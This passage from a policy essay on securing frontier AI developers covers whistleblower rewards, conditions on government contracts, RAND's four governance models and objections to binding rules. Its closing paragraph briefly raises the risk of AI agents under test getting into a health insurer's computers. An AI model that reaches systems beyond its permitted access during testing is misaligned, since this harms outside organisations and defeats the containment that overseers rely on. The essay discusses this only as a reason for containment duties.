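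Whistleblower rewards would need a different design from the one used in finance. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. At those rates, California's maximum fine would yield a reward of at most $300,000 per violation, which wouldn't tempt an employee with several million dollars in company stock. A fixed reward paid from a public fund, or much larger fines, would work better.

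### Conditions on government contracts

A government can also refuse to buy from a developer with poor security. Security conditions on government contracts fall between pledges and regulation. A company can avoid them by not selling to the government, but it has to meet them once it signs a contract. Officials can write many purchasing rules without waiting for Congress.

The government already has some of the means to set security conditions on AI contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), its central purchasing agency, has an agreement with CAISI to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies may buy. An evaluation becomes a security condition only if the supplier can lose a sale because of a bad result. The GSA also runs FedRAMP, a programme that authorises cloud services for federal use.

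*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), proposes extending FedRAMP to AI developers. To receive an authorisation, a developer would work out which of three levels applied to it, submit a security plan and pass an assessment by an outside firm. It would have to report incidents, scan regularly for vulnerabilities and undergo periodic audits. The government could suspend or revoke the authorisation if the developer fell short.

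The levels would depend on the sensitivity of the government's data and the possible impact of a failure. That makes sense for protecting the buyer, but the danger from stolen weights depends on the model. An agency using a frontier model to draft leaflets might need only the lowest level, yet a thief who stole that model's weights would get the same capabilities as one who stole them from an intelligence contractor. To deal with theft, the government would need an extra condition covering the developer's own systems, whatever the agency uses the model for.

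Federal buyers also have less financial leverage than their size suggests. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. A developer selling at that price won't spend heavily on security to keep the revenue, but it may spend to keep its reputation, since banks and hospitals could treat a federal authorisation as a sign of quality. This indirect incentive is probably stronger than the one from the contracts.

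The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how the same power can be used for other purposes. When the company refused some military uses of its models in February 2026, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a hostile country might use for spying or sabotage. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they looked like retaliation. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation during the litigation.

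The Pentagon is entitled to choose another supplier if it dislikes a company's terms. But it used a security label in a dispute about permitted uses, so other buyers can no longer assume that the label is about security. Developers also learned that they can lose government business because of a safeguard, even though purchasing conditions were supposed to reward safeguards.

Clear rules would reduce this danger. The government could publish its security conditions before it asks for bids, have an outside firm assess whether suppliers meet them, and give rejected suppliers written reasons that they can challenge. A determined administration could still exclude a supplier without justification, but the exclusion would be easier to spot and to overturn in court.

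### RAND's four models

Authorisation for federal use is one of four approaches in the RAND study. Mitch and colleagues examined seven security regimes in US industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They rated the likely effects of each approach:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
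| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards enforced by the government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements, because nobody has tried all four on AI developers. But they fit the record of voluntary programmes in other industries fairly well.

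RAND expects only the first approach to defend against foreign governments. It would require Congress to create an institute in the Commerce Department that would set the standards, inspect developers in person and try to break into their systems. The institute could order repairs, impose rising penalties and suspend a developer's operations.

Under industry-led certification, an outside firm would audit each company, a committee would review the result, and a public registry would list the companies that passed. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, told Roll Call that self-imposed rules might lead to a similar certification, like the international standards for quality management. The September accord includes outside auditors but no common standard or registry.

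The fourth approach leaves security to market forces but adds help that only a government can give, such as intelligence about attackers, background checks on staff and attempts by government specialists to break in. Developers would probably welcome most of it. But a company could receive excellent intelligence and still decide that acting on it was too expensive.

Mitch and colleagues conclude from the seven regimes that an effective one needs four elements: a capable leading body, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Regimes that were weak in one or more of these had more gaps. By these criteria, SB 53 has enforcement, but it lets companies write most of the requirements and relies heavily on their self-reporting. Illinois's audits will improve verification without setting a stricter standard. The September accord is weakest on enforcement.

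The study also recommends matching the burden to a company's risk and resources, and openly involving the industry in the design. Both should make companies more willing to comply. Consulting the industry has limits, though, because a developer has a strong incentive to ask for a standard it already meets.

### Objections to binding rules

Critics say AI rules become outdated too quickly. A threshold of 10^26 operations could become useless if developers learned to train dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, and a list of required defences can go out of date in months. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

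But some rules go out of date more slowly than others. A duty to tell victims within three days will make as much sense in 2030 as it does now, and so will a duty to let an independent team try to steal the weights every year. Legislators can put such duties in the law and leave thresholds and technical details to an agency or a code of practice that can change them faster. The federal pipeline rules took this approach after the Colonial attack, and the agency rewrote them within about a year. The objection is therefore much stronger against detailed statutes than against duties to report, test and submit to audits.

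The second problem is that agencies lack expertise. CAISI has a small budget, and CISA is short of staff. A regulator that can't tell good security from bad will check paperwork, which costs companies money without preventing theft. A new board like Warner's would start with the same shortage and would have to hire from the companies it regulates.

Money would help with this, and it could come from fees on the companies, which is how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget. If the six companies in the September accord each paid $14 million a year, they would raise the $84 million that IFP estimates a fully equipped testing centre needs. Private auditors could also do some of the work, provided the government licensed them and sometimes repeated their checks. Recruitment would take a few years even with the money, so it would be sensible to start with duties that are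 easy to verify, such as incident reports.

Compliance costs may also favour large firms. An annual audit costing $5 million would barely affect a company with revenue of $20 billion but could ruin one with revenue of $20 million. The state laws avoid most of this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, although a company just under that threshold could still own a very dangerous model. Duties to protect weights and contain tests should therefore depend on what a model can do, and small companies could get financial help to meet them.

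Large companies also object to audits. NetChoice, a technology industry group, criticised the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft Great American AI Act and warned that sharing data could expose trade secrets (ArcaMax). The trade secrets concern is reasonable, because auditors who visit every leading developer would be attractive targets for spies. The law could require auditors to work on the developer's premises and leave with only their conclusions.

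Foreign developers can escape some of these rules. The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in Europe, wherever they are based, but a regulator would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no staff or assets there. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and attackers could switch to one if American models became harder to misuse. The objection is therefore strong for misuse, and it will get stronger as the best foreign models catch up.

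The argument that Chinese competitors wouldn't be bound by American rules is much weaker for theft and for accidents in testing. It isn't any safer for OpenAI to leave its weights exposed, or for its agents to enter a health insurer's computers, because a Chinese company is free to do the same. Duties to secure weights and to contain agents during testing would protect Americans and their allies even if no other country adopted them.
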